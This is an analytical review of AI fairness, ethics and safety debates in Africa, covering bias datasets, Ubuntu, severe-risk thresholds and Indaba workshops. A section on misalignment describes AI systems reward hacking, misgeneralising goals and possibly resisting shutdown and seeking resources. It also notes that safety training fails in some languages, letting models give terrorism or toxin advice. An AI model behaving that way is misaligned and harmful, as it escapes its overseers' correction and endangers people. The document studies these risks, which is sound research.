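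Asiedu and colleagues examine fairness in health care. In the United States, race is an obvious attribute to check when testing a model for bias. Checking it would reveal much less in most African countries, because about 80% of people on the continent are black, most identify by nationality or ethnic group, and health questionnaires do not usually ask about race. Race matters more in South Africa than in most of the region. A hospital in Accra could compare its model's results for black and white patients, find no difference, and miss that the model fails people who speak Dagbani or live far from a city. Asiedu and colleagues want engineers to also check for differences by ethnicity, language, literacy, and urban or rural residence. They also want researchers to consider a country's colonial history when choosing which health problems to study, since outside funders often influence that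 choice. For a later study, *Nteasee* (2024), researchers asked African experts and the public about fairness and colonialism.

Newer evidence supports the point about ethnicity. Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, arranged telephone interviews with 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and asked each for 10 to 15 common stereotypes. Of the 3,534 stereotypes recorded in English, 1,919 were about ethnic groups. Race ranked high only in South Africa. The Swahili portion shared four group names with an earlier collection that also covered Kenya, and added 168 new ones. Recruiting participants by ethnic group may have encouraged some of them to think about ethnicity, but that is unlikely to explain such a large share.

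Verma and colleagues tested whether six leading models would link a group to a stereotype when nothing in the text justified it. For Kenyan stereotypes in English, the rate ranged from 19.1% for GPT-4o to 36.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some models did this less often in the local language than in English. The researchers suspect that these models often could not write meaningfully in it, so a low score may reflect poor Swahili rather than fairness.

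A second dataset, *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025), complicates the argument. It contains 1,163 stereotypes collected from 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. Nine of the eleven models tested showed a significant preference for the stereotypes over their opposites, and this preference was clearest for age, profession and gender. Northern engineers already test for bias in those categories, but they would still need to learn which stereotypes people in Dakar or Lagos hold within each one.

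All three teams adapt Northern methods. Asiedu and colleagues rely on the standard account of how bias enters at each stage of building a model, and Verma and colleagues had translators adapt an existing English test. Several members of both teams work for Google. The teams accept that engineers should measure fairness but object to what the measurements leave out. Their practical work on language and health is close to what many people at the Indaba do, although none of the teams claims to speak for the Indaba.

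### Principles without African authors

Jecker and colleagues cited *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) for the absence of African guidelines. That review counted 20 guidelines from American organisations and 14 from British ones, but it was not exhaustive. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists six recommendations that Research ICT Africa, where Liz Orembo works, published in 2019. One was to define African values for AI and align AI frameworks with them.

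Governments have the same problem when others present them with a finished text. At the 2019 G20 summit, South Africa, India and Indonesia refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows between countries. Mohamed and colleagues report that these governments did not see their concerns and priorities reflected in it.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a harder case because Africans helped to write it. Yilma (2025), of the University of Leeds, notes in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that Africans held six of the 24 places on the expert group that drafted it. The group added a passage on living in "interconnected societies", partly to include Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people. But the passage does not name Ubuntu, and Yilma complains that it presents the idea without any context.

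Some scholars in South Africa call this sort of inclusion tokenism. In the abstract for a Stellenbosch University philosophy seminar, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics* (2025), Anye Nyamnjoh warns that debates on AI often reduce Africa's contribution to a single mention of Ubuntu. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which an author sets out a problem such as biased data, offers Ubuntu as the alternative and praises care and solidarity, but does not explain what anyone should do differently.

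The same essay gives privacy as an exception. Companies normally ask each person for consent, but one person's data can reveal a good deal about relatives and neighbours. Someone who took Ubuntu seriously would therefore give the community a say in how others use the data, which would change what a company has to do.

African writers also disagree about what African values are. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, Segun (2024) argues that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics prize two primary values, which the spread of AI may endanger. Yilma, who is more doubtful, examined five national AI strategies and found that only Benin's drew on Ubuntu, and only indirectly. The sample is small and limited to strategies available in English, but governments would probably mention Ubuntu more often if it were the continent's agreed ethics. *Beyond a buzzword*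 also cites Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminist thought to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu. Participants in the 2026 Indaba workshop on African values were working on this question, which philosophers have not settled either.

This matters for priorities because critics of both Northern agendas often appeal to African values. A funder cannot use such an appeal to decide whether to pay for a speech dataset or a test of frontier models unless someone specifies which values are meant and what follows from them.

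In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) propose keeping universal principles and using Ubuntu to apply them. Respect for autonomy, for example, usually means that a person decides alone, but they allow that relatives and neighbours can help someone choose freely. Gwagwa, an ethicist at Utrecht University, had attended United Nations workshops in Ghana and Tunisia, where participants agreed that Africa could learn from the North's mistakes by settling on a set of values before developing the technology.

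African values and existing AI ethics guidelines share much of their content. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed freedom from discrimination among African values, and Yilma points out that most AI ethics guidelines already include it. A Ghanaian regulator who wants to stop a foreign company from discriminating can therefore cite a rule that the company already claims to follow, without first deciding what Ubuntu requires.

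### "AI for good" and the data behind it

Companies and international organisations use the phrase "AI for good" for programmes that apply AI to social goals, such as ending hunger or widening access to education. In an interview with the AI Now Institute before the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India, Birhane criticised these programmes but did not discuss extinction.

Birhane argued that hunger and violence against women are political problems, which no model can solve. She also said the label helps companies deflect criticism of the damage they do elsewhere, and she named Microsoft and Google. Microsoft and Google DeepMind both supported the 2025 Indaba, so her criticism extends to the community's own funders. She said governments are adopting AI based on promises, and should ask for sound proof that it helps people instead of leaving critics to prove that it does harm.

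Birhane had earlier worked on the data that such programmes collect. Abebe, Aruleba, Birhane and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten African data experts from universities, governments, startups and think tanks for *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*. Two of Birhane's co-authors were at the University of the Witwatersrand, where the Indaba began. To protect the experts' identities, the team turned their accounts into fictional cases and included a problem only if at least three experts had raised it.

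In one case, a researcher in the fictional country of Wolonda wins a two-year grant from a Northern foundation to help livestock farmers. His team collects farm records and genetic data on crops and animals, but nobody sets rules for storing or sharing the data. When the grant ends, the team uses the data to start a company that sells farming advice, and keeps the data at a university in the foundation's home country. The farmers, who had been reluctant to share their data, now trust the researcher even less.

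The case shows how a well-intentioned project can end in extraction without anyone planning it. It doesn't show how often this happens, since the team interviewed ten experts and nobody specifically as a farmer. The man who starts the company works in Wolonda, so the case is not simply one of the North exploiting the South. In another case, farmers refuse to give soil samples to a doctoral student from elsewhere in Africa because they fear the government will use the results to claim their land.

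Abebe and colleagues also cite research showing that outside funders supply up to 90% of the money for health research in Zambia, which leaves Zambian researchers little room to negotiate over what to study. Critics make the same complaint about funding for work on extinction risk, but here it applies to projects that almost everyone would call useful. Among other remedies, the team proposes clearer legal rules and a period in which African researchers can use data before others can.

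In the interview, Birhane said she would drop the term "AI for good" and support small groups that build technology for their own communities, but she did not name any. The Indaba has honoured such projects. In its 2026 awards, it gave second place for impact to Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou, who is building language tools for Chad. Native speakers have helped his project gather more than 68,000 transcribed recordings across 16 dialects of the Sara language family. According to the awards announcement, the work reaches an estimated four million speakers, but there is no information on how many use the tools or what they gain. By Birhane's own standard, small projects should publish that evidence too, though they have far less money to collect it.

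### Changing how researchers work

Mohamed and colleagues wanted to change the daily practice of AI research instead of adding to the lists of principles. They call their approach "decolonial" because it aims to undo patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule. Their practical proposals include the following:

- Researchers who define fairness should ask whom the definition protects and whom it leaves out.
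- Developers should document what a dataset contains and what it lacks, and do the same for the limits of a finished model.
- Design teams should work with the people a system will affect, for instance through citizens' juries or joint research.
- Safety researchers should consider "social safety" alongside technical safety.

The last proposal bears most directly on the safety agenda. Technical safety researchers study the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it does, while Mohamed and colleagues ask who decides what the designers should want. A program that screens welfare claims could do exactly what a ministry asked for and still harm claimants who had no say in the request. Closing the gap would not help those claimants, and might lead the program to harm them more efficiently.

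The authors also want researchers at the centre of the industry to learn from people outside it. They give the example of software that scores how abusive a piece of writing is. The people it affected exposed its limitations, and the developers improved later versions. They name the Indaba, which one of them helped found, among the grassroots groups that deserve support. They caution that dividing the world into North and South can oversimplify people's lives.

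Mohamed and his co-authors do not offer a tested programme. Several of the tools they recommend came from Northern companies and professional bodies, and they do not explain how to measure social safety. They want researchers to add to technical safety work rather than abandon it, but they do not say how a funder should divide money between technical safety and the additional work.

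## Published arguments for taking up AI safety on African terms

Some African researchers want to adapt AI safety before taking it up, and they have done this in two ways. Some widen the term to cover harms that critics accuse the field of ignoring, such as surveillance and lost jobs. Others keep the narrow focus on severe harm from frontier AI and ask how such harm would come about in Nairobi or Lilongwe.

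A person can accept either approach without the other. A labour lawyer might welcome a definition of safety that includes call-centre jobs but have no interest in engineered pandemics. The two approaches are easy to confuse, partly because some of the same people have argued for both. Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge who coordinates the ILINA Program, wrote or co-wrote all the main papers for each approach, so counting the papers overstates how many people have argued for them independently.

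### Widening the term

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a wide definition of AI safety. It describes AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier models. Samuel Segun, who also wrote about AI and African ethical values, and six of the other 24 authors work at the Global Center on AI Governance. Most of the rest come from policy institutes and universities.

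They sort Africa's risks under three headings from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm. OpenAI, for example, banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election.
- Malfunction is harm that nobody intended. A diagnostic tool may go offline during a power cut, or a social media company's filter may miss hate speech, as Meta's did during the war in Tigray.
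- Systemic risks come from the wider effects of AI on society. Companies may automate the outsourced office work that Kenya and Ghana have tried to attract, and discarded hardware may add to the electronic waste at Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra.

Segun and colleagues keep the original report's headings but change the content under them. The original report put biological attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunction. Segun and colleagues do not discuss biological weapons, and they mention loss of control under malicious use, in a passage about drones, mercenaries and terrorists who might seize military equipment. In the narrow agenda, loss of control means that an AI system's operators can no longer correct it or switch it off. Their definition still includes the word "existential", but none of their African examples develops the idea.

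The wide version therefore keeps much of the narrow agenda's vocabulary and its main institution, the AI safety institute, but leaves out two of the dangers that governments created those institutes to study: pathogens and uncontrollable machines. An African official who endorses "AI safety" in this sense may not have taken a view on either.

Some of the examples also go beyond the paper's definition, which concerns frontier models. Facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, use AI, but not frontier AI. The Nigerian government's request that Twitter let it delete posts need not involve AI. A category that includes that request no longer separates AI safety from internet freedom.

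Segun presented these ideas at a University of Cape Town webinar in June 2025. According to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), he distinguished safety, which concerns whether a system behaves reliably, from ethics, which concerns whether systems and societies are just. But he still included exploited labour, human rights and environmental damage under safety. His colleague Jantina De Vries raised a different worry, asking whether ethics would lose its critical edge if safety absorbed it, because people might start to treat political problems as technical ones.

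Police surveillance in Uganda illustrates De Vries's point. The police say facial recognition cameras have helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear officers will use the cameras against the opposition. An engineer who treats this as a safety problem might reduce the error rate, but the cameras would then identify protesters more accurately, which is the opposite of what the activists want.

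The wide definition still has a practical use. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a group that campaigns against surveillance has a better claim to a place there if surveillance counts as a safety issue. But a term this wide means little more than "harm connected with AI", so it doesn't help a funder decide which harm to address first or an engineer decide what a model would have to do to fail a test.

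### How much safety activity there is

The best-known figure from Segun and colleagues is that only 11 of the 41 African states assessed (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It comes from the Global Center on AI Governance's Global Index on Responsible AI. A country counted if researchers found evidence of any one of three things: government frameworks, government actions or work by groups outside government.

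That standard is easy to meet. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three, and part of its evidence was a passage in a digital master plan about the need for a future AI strategy. The researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed the African Union's strategy, South Africa's draft policy framework and Kenya's entry into the international network of safety institutes. They also might not have found everything in the other 30 countries. The figure is reasonable evidence that governments had done little by late 2023, but it doesn't measure machine learning researchers' opinions, and it is out of date on what governments are doing now.

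Segun and colleagues propose five actions in response:

- Governments should base AI policy on human rights and give affected communities a part in decisions.
- Africa should have its own AI safety institute, which would test locally developed models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public about AI and its risks.
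- Engineers should build early warning systems for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security for all 55 member states, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The institute and the language benchmarks would also be useful to people who care only about severe risk, because a laboratory that can test a model's Hausa for hate speech can also test it for advice on weapons. The early warning system is the most awkward proposal because it would monitor social media, messaging and radio in many languages, and Segun and colleagues themselves warn that several African governments use such technology against their opponents. EthicsLab asks how anyone could build these tools without reinforcing surveillance. That question would need an answer before a government ran the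 system.

Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a September 2025 webinar on the paper by Segun and his co-authors, where the discussion returned to the narrow agenda. Darlington Akogo, a Ghanaian AI developer, spoke about prompting an AI agent to design toxic substances, a danger the paper does not cover. He warned that someone could already be using such technology to make substances "that none of us are prepared for", and thought people were not taking this seriously enough. Scott Timcke, one of Segun's co-authors, agreed that nobody should neglect the subject. He also said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some."

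### Why severe risk might fall hardest on poorer countries

A second group of writers accepts that frontier AI could cause mass death and argues that this gives poorer countries more reason to act. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (December 2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan wrote that there was good reason to worry that continued scaling of AI would produce systems whose goals conflict with human values. They asked what countries that do not build such systems could do about it.

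A year later, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, set out the dangers for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They expected these within five to ten years. They describe six dangers, and tie most of them to a weakness that many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America share:

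- Poorer countries have built export industries on cheap labour, and companies could automate that work or bring it home.
- Countries with frequent wars could see deadlier ones, fought with autonomous weapons or new biological agents.
- Rulers in countries with weak courts could use AI to watch and censor people cheaply. Autocrats might also prefer machines to soldiers, because soldiers sometimes refuse orders out of conscience.
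- AI systems could manipulate people more easily where trust in technology is high and schooling is limited.
- Models built mainly on Western data and values could push other cultures further to the margins.
- Misaligned systems could kill very large numbers of people, and possibly everyone.

The passage on war is the most developed because in it Abungu and colleagues answer the obvious objection that armed groups in poor countries lack the expertise and computing power to build advanced weapons. They argue that these groups would not need to build the weapons themselves. Critics have accused Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of arming the sides in Sudan's war, and drones have already spread through smuggling and the adaptation of commercial models. AI weapons could spread in the same ways.

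The argument about manipulation is weaker. It rests on surveys in which people in countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa reported more trust in AI, and on studies that link less education with belief in misinformation. None of this evidence measures whether an AI system can manipulate people in Kampala more easily than people in Toronto. People may also report trust in a technology because it has helped them.

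According to the misalignment argument, developers who train a system with rewards cannot specify everything they want, so the system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what they meant. Human raters can correct some of this, but they sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake. A sufficiently capable system with a wrong goal might then resist being switched off and seek resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Abungu and colleagues see a small-scale sign of the problem in game-playing programs that exploited glitches instead of playing well.

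Unlike the other five dangers, this one does not depend on any weakness particular to poorer countries. Abungu and colleagues connect it to those countries on moral grounds. They think mass death there would be especially unjust if it came from technology that mainly benefits the North, and they note that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in many communities' traditions. Jecker and colleagues used non-Western traditions to argue against longtermism, but Abungu and colleagues find a reason to fear extinction in some of those traditions.

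Their conclusion also conflicts with the wide definition of safety. They say that concern about AI "in a general way will not suffice", and that governments need expert groups devoted to highly capable AI. They doubt that domestic laws would give enough protection, because people could reach a banned model through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and the data centres running it might be abroad. They therefore want poorer countries to influence AI during its development by forming coalitions and putting pressure on AI companies and Western governments. The main gap in their plan is that they do not explain what such a coalition could offer or withhold.

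In their brief on Africa, Wiaterek and colleagues argue for taking part anyway, on the practical ground that members of the international network of safety institutes share information about risks that they will not volunteer to outsiders. They propose that the Africa AI Council set up a working group of experts and then a permanent regional task force, since single countries may need two years or more to build national bodies. They call this "sovereign" capacity, meaning that African experts could assess a foreign model without relying on its developer's word. The idea is close to the theme of the 2026 Indaba, although the organisers in Lagos emphasised building systems more than guarding against them. Wiaterek and colleagues would build on several institutions, including the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand, where Benjamin Rosman works.

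### A definition of severe harm

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn this concern into research. It argues that testers design most safety evaluations for places with steady electricity, enough doctors and widely used languages, and then assume the results hold elsewhere. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable power. A model may pass its tests and still contribute to a disaster there because nobody tested it under those conditions.

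Orembo makes a similar complaint about frontier testing, but her examples are mostly everyday harms such as unfair credit scores. Ireri and colleagues consider only "severe AI risks", which they define as material risks that frontier AI will cause death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage equal to 5% of a country's gross domestic product.

Ireri and colleagues looked at recent African catastrophes to set their threshold for deaths. Attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum killed hundreds of civilians in about a day in 2020. Boko Haram killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days. The crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 over five months. They concluded that the speed of killing matters as well as the total. Their main threshold is thousands of casualties over months, but hundreds within weeks also qualify.

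Ireri and colleagues set their main threshold for deaths close to the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Lawmakers have set lower thresholds, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's frontier AI law and 100 in New York's. Ireri and colleagues differ much more from the companies on the monetary threshold.

### What 5% of GDP means in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI both put the economic threshold for catastrophic or severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues use the example of a disaster that costs $200 billion to illustrate the problem with this threshold. Britain could spend its reserves, borrow the rest and recover, but Kenya, which has about $10 billion in foreign reserves, would probably face a currency collapse and decades of dependence on international bailouts.

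Recent figures extend the comparison to a second African country. For 2025, the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Kenya* gives $135.9 billion, and its *Malawi* gives $14.92 billion. The proposed threshold is 5% of each figure. The table uses Ireri and colleagues' approximate figure for Britain.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $135.9 billion | $6.8 billion | 147% |
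| Malawi | $14.92 billion | $746 million | 1,340% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |

Whatever the companies intended, their $200 billion threshold suits an economy of roughly Britain's size, where it is close to 5% of GDP. An AI-driven disaster could destroy the equivalent of Malawi's entire annual output and cause less than a tenth of that loss. Even the loss of a full year's output in Kenya would fall below the threshold.

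The proposed threshold of 5% of GDP is stricter than the $1 billion used in California and New York only for countries with a GDP below $20 billion, such as Malawi. In larger economies, a flat $1 billion would cover more disasters. Kenya's threshold under the proposal would be almost $7 billion, so a Kenyan regulator who wanted the most protective rule might do better to copy California.

A threshold set as a percentage of GDP also changes in dollar terms from year to year. Kenya's rose from $5.4 billion in 2023, when its GDP was $107.5 billion, to $6.8 billion two years later. The World Bank converts local currency at official exchange rates, so a fall in the shilling would lower the threshold even if Kenyans produced as much as before. Ireri and colleagues admit that the level is debatable. They chose 5% because a country could probably recover from such a loss, while most ordinary problems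 would not reach it.

A relative economic threshold would matter only for disasters that destroy wealth without killing thousands of people, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks and payment systems for weeks. The companies' definitions already count thousands of deaths, so they would include an AI-assisted epidemic in Malawi whatever it cost. A new threshold would not by itself change the tests, since testing whether a model can break into a bank's network is much the same wherever the bank is. A lower threshold would mainly affect whether the company treats a less serious ability as a concern when it judges the results.

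### From hazard to disaster

Ireri and colleagues borrow a model from disaster research to explain why the same AI system could be safe in one country and dangerous in another. In this model, a hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, and exposure is the extent to which people and systems come into contact with the hazard.

Ireri and colleagues illustrate their argument with the World Health Organization's global campaign to eradicate malaria, which ran from 1955 to 1969. The campaign relied mainly on spraying and adapted little to local conditions. It succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker and more people were at risk. Ireri and colleagues suggest that controlling the disease might have worked better there than trying to eliminate it, and that the planners had concentrated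 too much on the hazard. They think AI testers are making the same mistake when they measure what a model can do and pay little attention to where people will use it.

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If one of these tools mistook the first cases of a deadly fever for malaria, the mistake would be the hazard in the model. The shortage of staff who could overrule the tool would be a vulnerability. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary. Exposure would depend on how many clinics used the tool and how many patients they saw.

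Ireri and colleagues add two conditions for calling a risk severe. The first is amplification, meaning that frontier AI must turn an existing danger into a catastrophe that would not have happened without it. They take this from the "but-for" test in law, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's action. The second is suddenness, meaning that the harm must arrive quickly enough to seem like a break with the past and to overwhelm people's usual ways of coping.

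The amplification condition is hard to meet in the places Ireri and colleagues care about. In the fever example, an understaffed clinic without AI might also have missed the outbreak. If so, the case fails the test even if thousands die, because the tool was not necessary to the disaster. The weaker a health system is, the more harm a bad tool can do, but the harder it is to show that the harm would not have happened anyway. Ireri and colleagues chose a strict test so that scarce resources would go where removing the AI risk would prevent the most harm. A tester could keep that aim with a looser rule, for example by estimating how many additional deaths the AI caused.

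This approach differs most clearly from the wide definition in requiring harm to be sudden. Ireri and colleagues say that 1,000 deaths spread over a decade may be better described as a societal impact of AI than as a severe risk, because preventing them requires different methods. Their framework would leave out the slow exclusion of informal workers from credit, which Orembo calls existential, and most of the environmental and labour problems that Segun and colleagues list. Abungu, Shock and Stephanie Kasaon co-wrote both papers, so they presumably think the definitions serve different purposes.

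The framework is a way to choose tests, and Ireri and colleagues have not used it to estimate how likely any disaster is. They recommend several methods for the next step, each suited to a particular shortage:

- A team with little money can start from similar events in the past, such as episodes of mass violence in which inflammatory messages spread faster than officials could respond, and then adjust for what AI changes.
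- Where few people know both AI and local conditions, AI specialists can estimate what models will be able to do, while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate what would follow. Organisers can give more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers.
- Where few people are online, planners can imagine how AI would reach them indirectly. Someone might use a model to write incitement and spread it by radio or text message.
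- Where the state is weak, analysts can examine who is supposed to control a system and how that control might fail. An official who is meant to stop a faulty AI agent cannot do so if the internet connection has dropped.

All of these methods work best for dangers with some precedent. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers risks that AI makes worse but gives no procedure for wholly new ones. Loss of control over an advanced system would be a wholly new risk, so they treat misalignment separately.

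### Misalignment in Lagos and London

Ireri and colleagues divide a model's training into three parts and conclude from this that an AI system could not become misaligned in a distinctly African way.

The first part is optimisation, the mathematical procedure that adjusts a model to score better on some measure. The procedure is the same everywhere, so a model may exploit a loophole in the measure (known as reward hacking) "whether deployed in Lagos or London".

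The second part is the model's design. African developers use the same basic designs as everyone else, and the tendencies built into those designs can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal because that goal matched the right one throughout its training. For example, a program that learns to rank patients by urgency in hospitals where every urgent patient has a laboratory result may learn to look for laboratory results instead. Nobody would notice the error in those hospitals, but in a rural clinic without a laboratory the program could put the sickest people last.

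The third part is the data, including examples of what people consider a good answer. Here Africa does differ, because its languages, values and circumstances are less common in the data that developers use. Ireri and colleagues reply that every real dataset is a partial sample from a single distribution covering all of humanity, since people everywhere share basic needs and abilities. Using a model in conditions unlike those in its training, which researchers call distributional shift, reveals faults it already had. In their view, African conditions may expose such faults but do not create a new type.

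The argument about data is the weakest of the three. People can share basic needs and still disagree about what a machine should do for them, a point Mohamed and colleagues raised when they asked who decides what designers should want. A health assistant that tells only the patient about a diagnosis might do what its users want in London but offend a family in Lagos that expects to share the decision. The conclusion about mechanisms still holds, because the same mathematics would explain why the model failed to adapt. But different behaviours would count as failures in the two cities, and a tester would need to know both sets.

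Ireri and colleagues also blur the distinction between misalignment and misuse. Their main example is a model that knows biology and whose safety training fails in some languages, so someone could get it to help design a toxic agent. The model has a real fault, but the plan to hurt people comes from a person. Like the case of GPT-4 giving advice on terrorism in Zulu, the example is good evidence that severe misuse could start in a neglected language, but weaker evidence about AI systems that pursue aims of their own.

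Their conclusion gives Northern companies a selfish reason to test models in Africa. If African conditions reveal faults that exist everywhere, a company that fixes one also protects its customers in London. The conclusion also corrects a possible misreading of the earlier paper by Abungu and colleagues, that Africans would face extinction through misalignment in some special form. Extinction is still among the reasons for African governments to care about AI.

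### Whether this serves a Northern agenda

Critics could say, with a good deal of evidence, that these writers are fitting Africa into an agenda that others wrote. Segun and colleagues took their headings from a report commissioned by the British government's summit. Ireri and colleagues started from company thresholds, recommended testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and suggested that African researchers apply to OpenAI and Google DeepMind for computing grants, which would mean those companies were paying for tests of their own products. Shock's work on the paper had support from the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre, which also fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025).

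The Indaba has also taken money from the British foreign ministry and Google DeepMind, but few people conclude that its research on African languages is therefore a Northern project. Funding can influence which questions researchers ask without making their answers wrong. A better test is whether the African writers changed anything their funders or the companies might have preferred to leave alone. Ireri and colleagues did when they said the companies' economic threshold hides disasters in most African countries and asked the companies to replace it.

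Another form of the objection is that few of the authors are machine learning researchers from the Indaba community. The 2024 paper on highly capable AI had five authors: a doctoral student, a master's student and an undergraduate, all working on AI governance or law, along with a Canadian policy specialist and a project manager in Oxford with a background in engineering. Most of the 2026 paper's authors belong to the ILINA Program. The papers show that a group of African governance researchers takes severe risk seriously, but they are little evidence of what people who train models think.

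Shock, the machine learning researcher closest to severe-risk work in Africa, is the clearest link between the two groups. He moved from theoretical physics to machine learning and AI safety at the University of Cape Town. *Featured scientist*, a profile published by NITheCS, a South African institute for theoretical science, quotes him on the "well-founded fear" that accompanies excitement about AI and mentions the 2024 IndabaX. The university's *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025) names the Deep Learning Indaba among the hub's partner networks. In the same announcement, Shock called existential risks important but said that election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs had received far less attention and needed urgent study.

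Chinasa Okolo has both criticised AI safety and taken it up. She co-wrote the brief on African safety capacity and the paper by Ireri and colleagues. Her adoption is selective, as she uses the methods of safety research while disputing its priorities.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the other work that the same money and people could support. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the hardware to run the largest openly available models costs from $40,000 to more than $300,000, even second-hand. The cheapest would cost as much as 20 average IndabaX grants. They suggest using small models for routine checks and saving expensive ones for difficult cases. Smaller machines cost between $4,500 and $9,000, which makes some testing affordable, but it would still need the same few people as speech recognition and crop research.

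The value of testing depends largely on what an African government could do when a model fails. If only the company sees the result, African researchers will have done free quality control for a product made elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues want governments to write testing requirements into law, while Abungu and colleagues had warned that a country cannot stop its citizens from using a model on the internet. They can both be right, because governments are also customers. A health ministry that cannot stop people from using a chatbot at home can still refuse to install it in a thousand clinics, and it would need evidence from similar clinics to justify the refusal.

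## What Indaba and IndabaX programmes have made room for

Most of the people who have published on AI safety in Africa work outside the Indaba's technical core. Conference programmes better reflect that core's interests, because machine learning researchers propose many of the sessions and the Indaba's organisers choose among them. A session on a subject is evidence that someone wanted to run it and that the organisers thought it worth including, but not of how many people came or what they concluded.

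The Deep Learning Indaba's main programme included fairness as early as 2019, when it listed Emily Muller of Imperial College for an "AI and Fairness Workshop". AI safety got its own workshop under that name in 2023, at a national event.

### A safety workshop at IndabaX South Africa

Effective Altruism UCT, a student society at the University of Cape Town, organised the 2023 workshop as part of IndabaX South Africa. Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023) announced three talks:

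- Jonas Kgomo, on the African AI safety landscape. Kgomo had founded Equiano Research Lab, a new grassroots group that aimed to train young Africans for research on alignment and governance.
- Zainab Chirwa, on AI governance in Africa. Chirwa chaired the society and was in the final year of a law degree.
- Benjamin Sturgeon, with an introduction to technical AI safety research. Sturgeon, a former machine learning engineer, was trying to measure how much agency an AI system has when it learns by trial and reward.

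The Center for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, gave the workshop financial support, and Sturgeon's research depended on a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which belongs to the same movement. Because the organisers also came from the movement, a critic could fairly call the workshop an import. But the speakers were not visiting experts from the North. Chirwa and Sturgeon were based in Cape Town, and Kgomo also worked on language processing for African languages, one of the Indaba's main subjects.

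Two of the three titles described an introduction or a guided tour, which suggests that the society expected newcomers. None of the speakers held an academic post. Local organisers write each IndabaX programme, so the society had to convince only one national committee. The workshop is evidence that organisers in South Africa were open to the subject in 2023, but it is weak evidence about the dozens of other countries that hold an IndabaX.

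### The TrustAI workshops

TrustAI, a workshop on trustworthy AI at the main Indaba, has lasted longer. Its organisers called the 2023 workshop their second and the 2026 one their fourth. They also held one in 2025, so they must have skipped 2024.

*The Trustworthy AI Workshop @ DeepIndaba 2023* (TrustAI Workshop, 2023) was mainly concerned with models that fail outside the conditions of their training. It gives the example of a clinic whose equipment and patients differ from those in the training data, or whose patients have conditions the developers never saw. The organisers added that developing countries often import both data and models, which can create security problems and make decisions harder to explain. Their call for short papers (TrustAI Workshop, 2023) asked for work on auditing, robustness, uncertainty, fairness, privacy, security and explanation. Frontier safety researchers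 study several of the same problems, including models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards, although they may be worrying about much larger disasters than a failure in a hospital.

At the same Indaba, Deborah Kanubala, a doctoral student in Germany, led a tutorial on fairness in machine learning and served on the committee that selected attendees, according to Saarland University's *Deborah Kanubala is co-organizing Deep Learning Indaba* (2023). She was a speaker at TrustAI in 2026. Fairness has had people inside the Indaba who return year after year, which makes it much easier to keep a subject on the programme.

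TrustAI did not meet in 2024, but Abeba Birhane raised related concerns that October as awards chair. She told members that "our own communities tend to pay the highest price" when AI fails, and that its promised benefits might never come.

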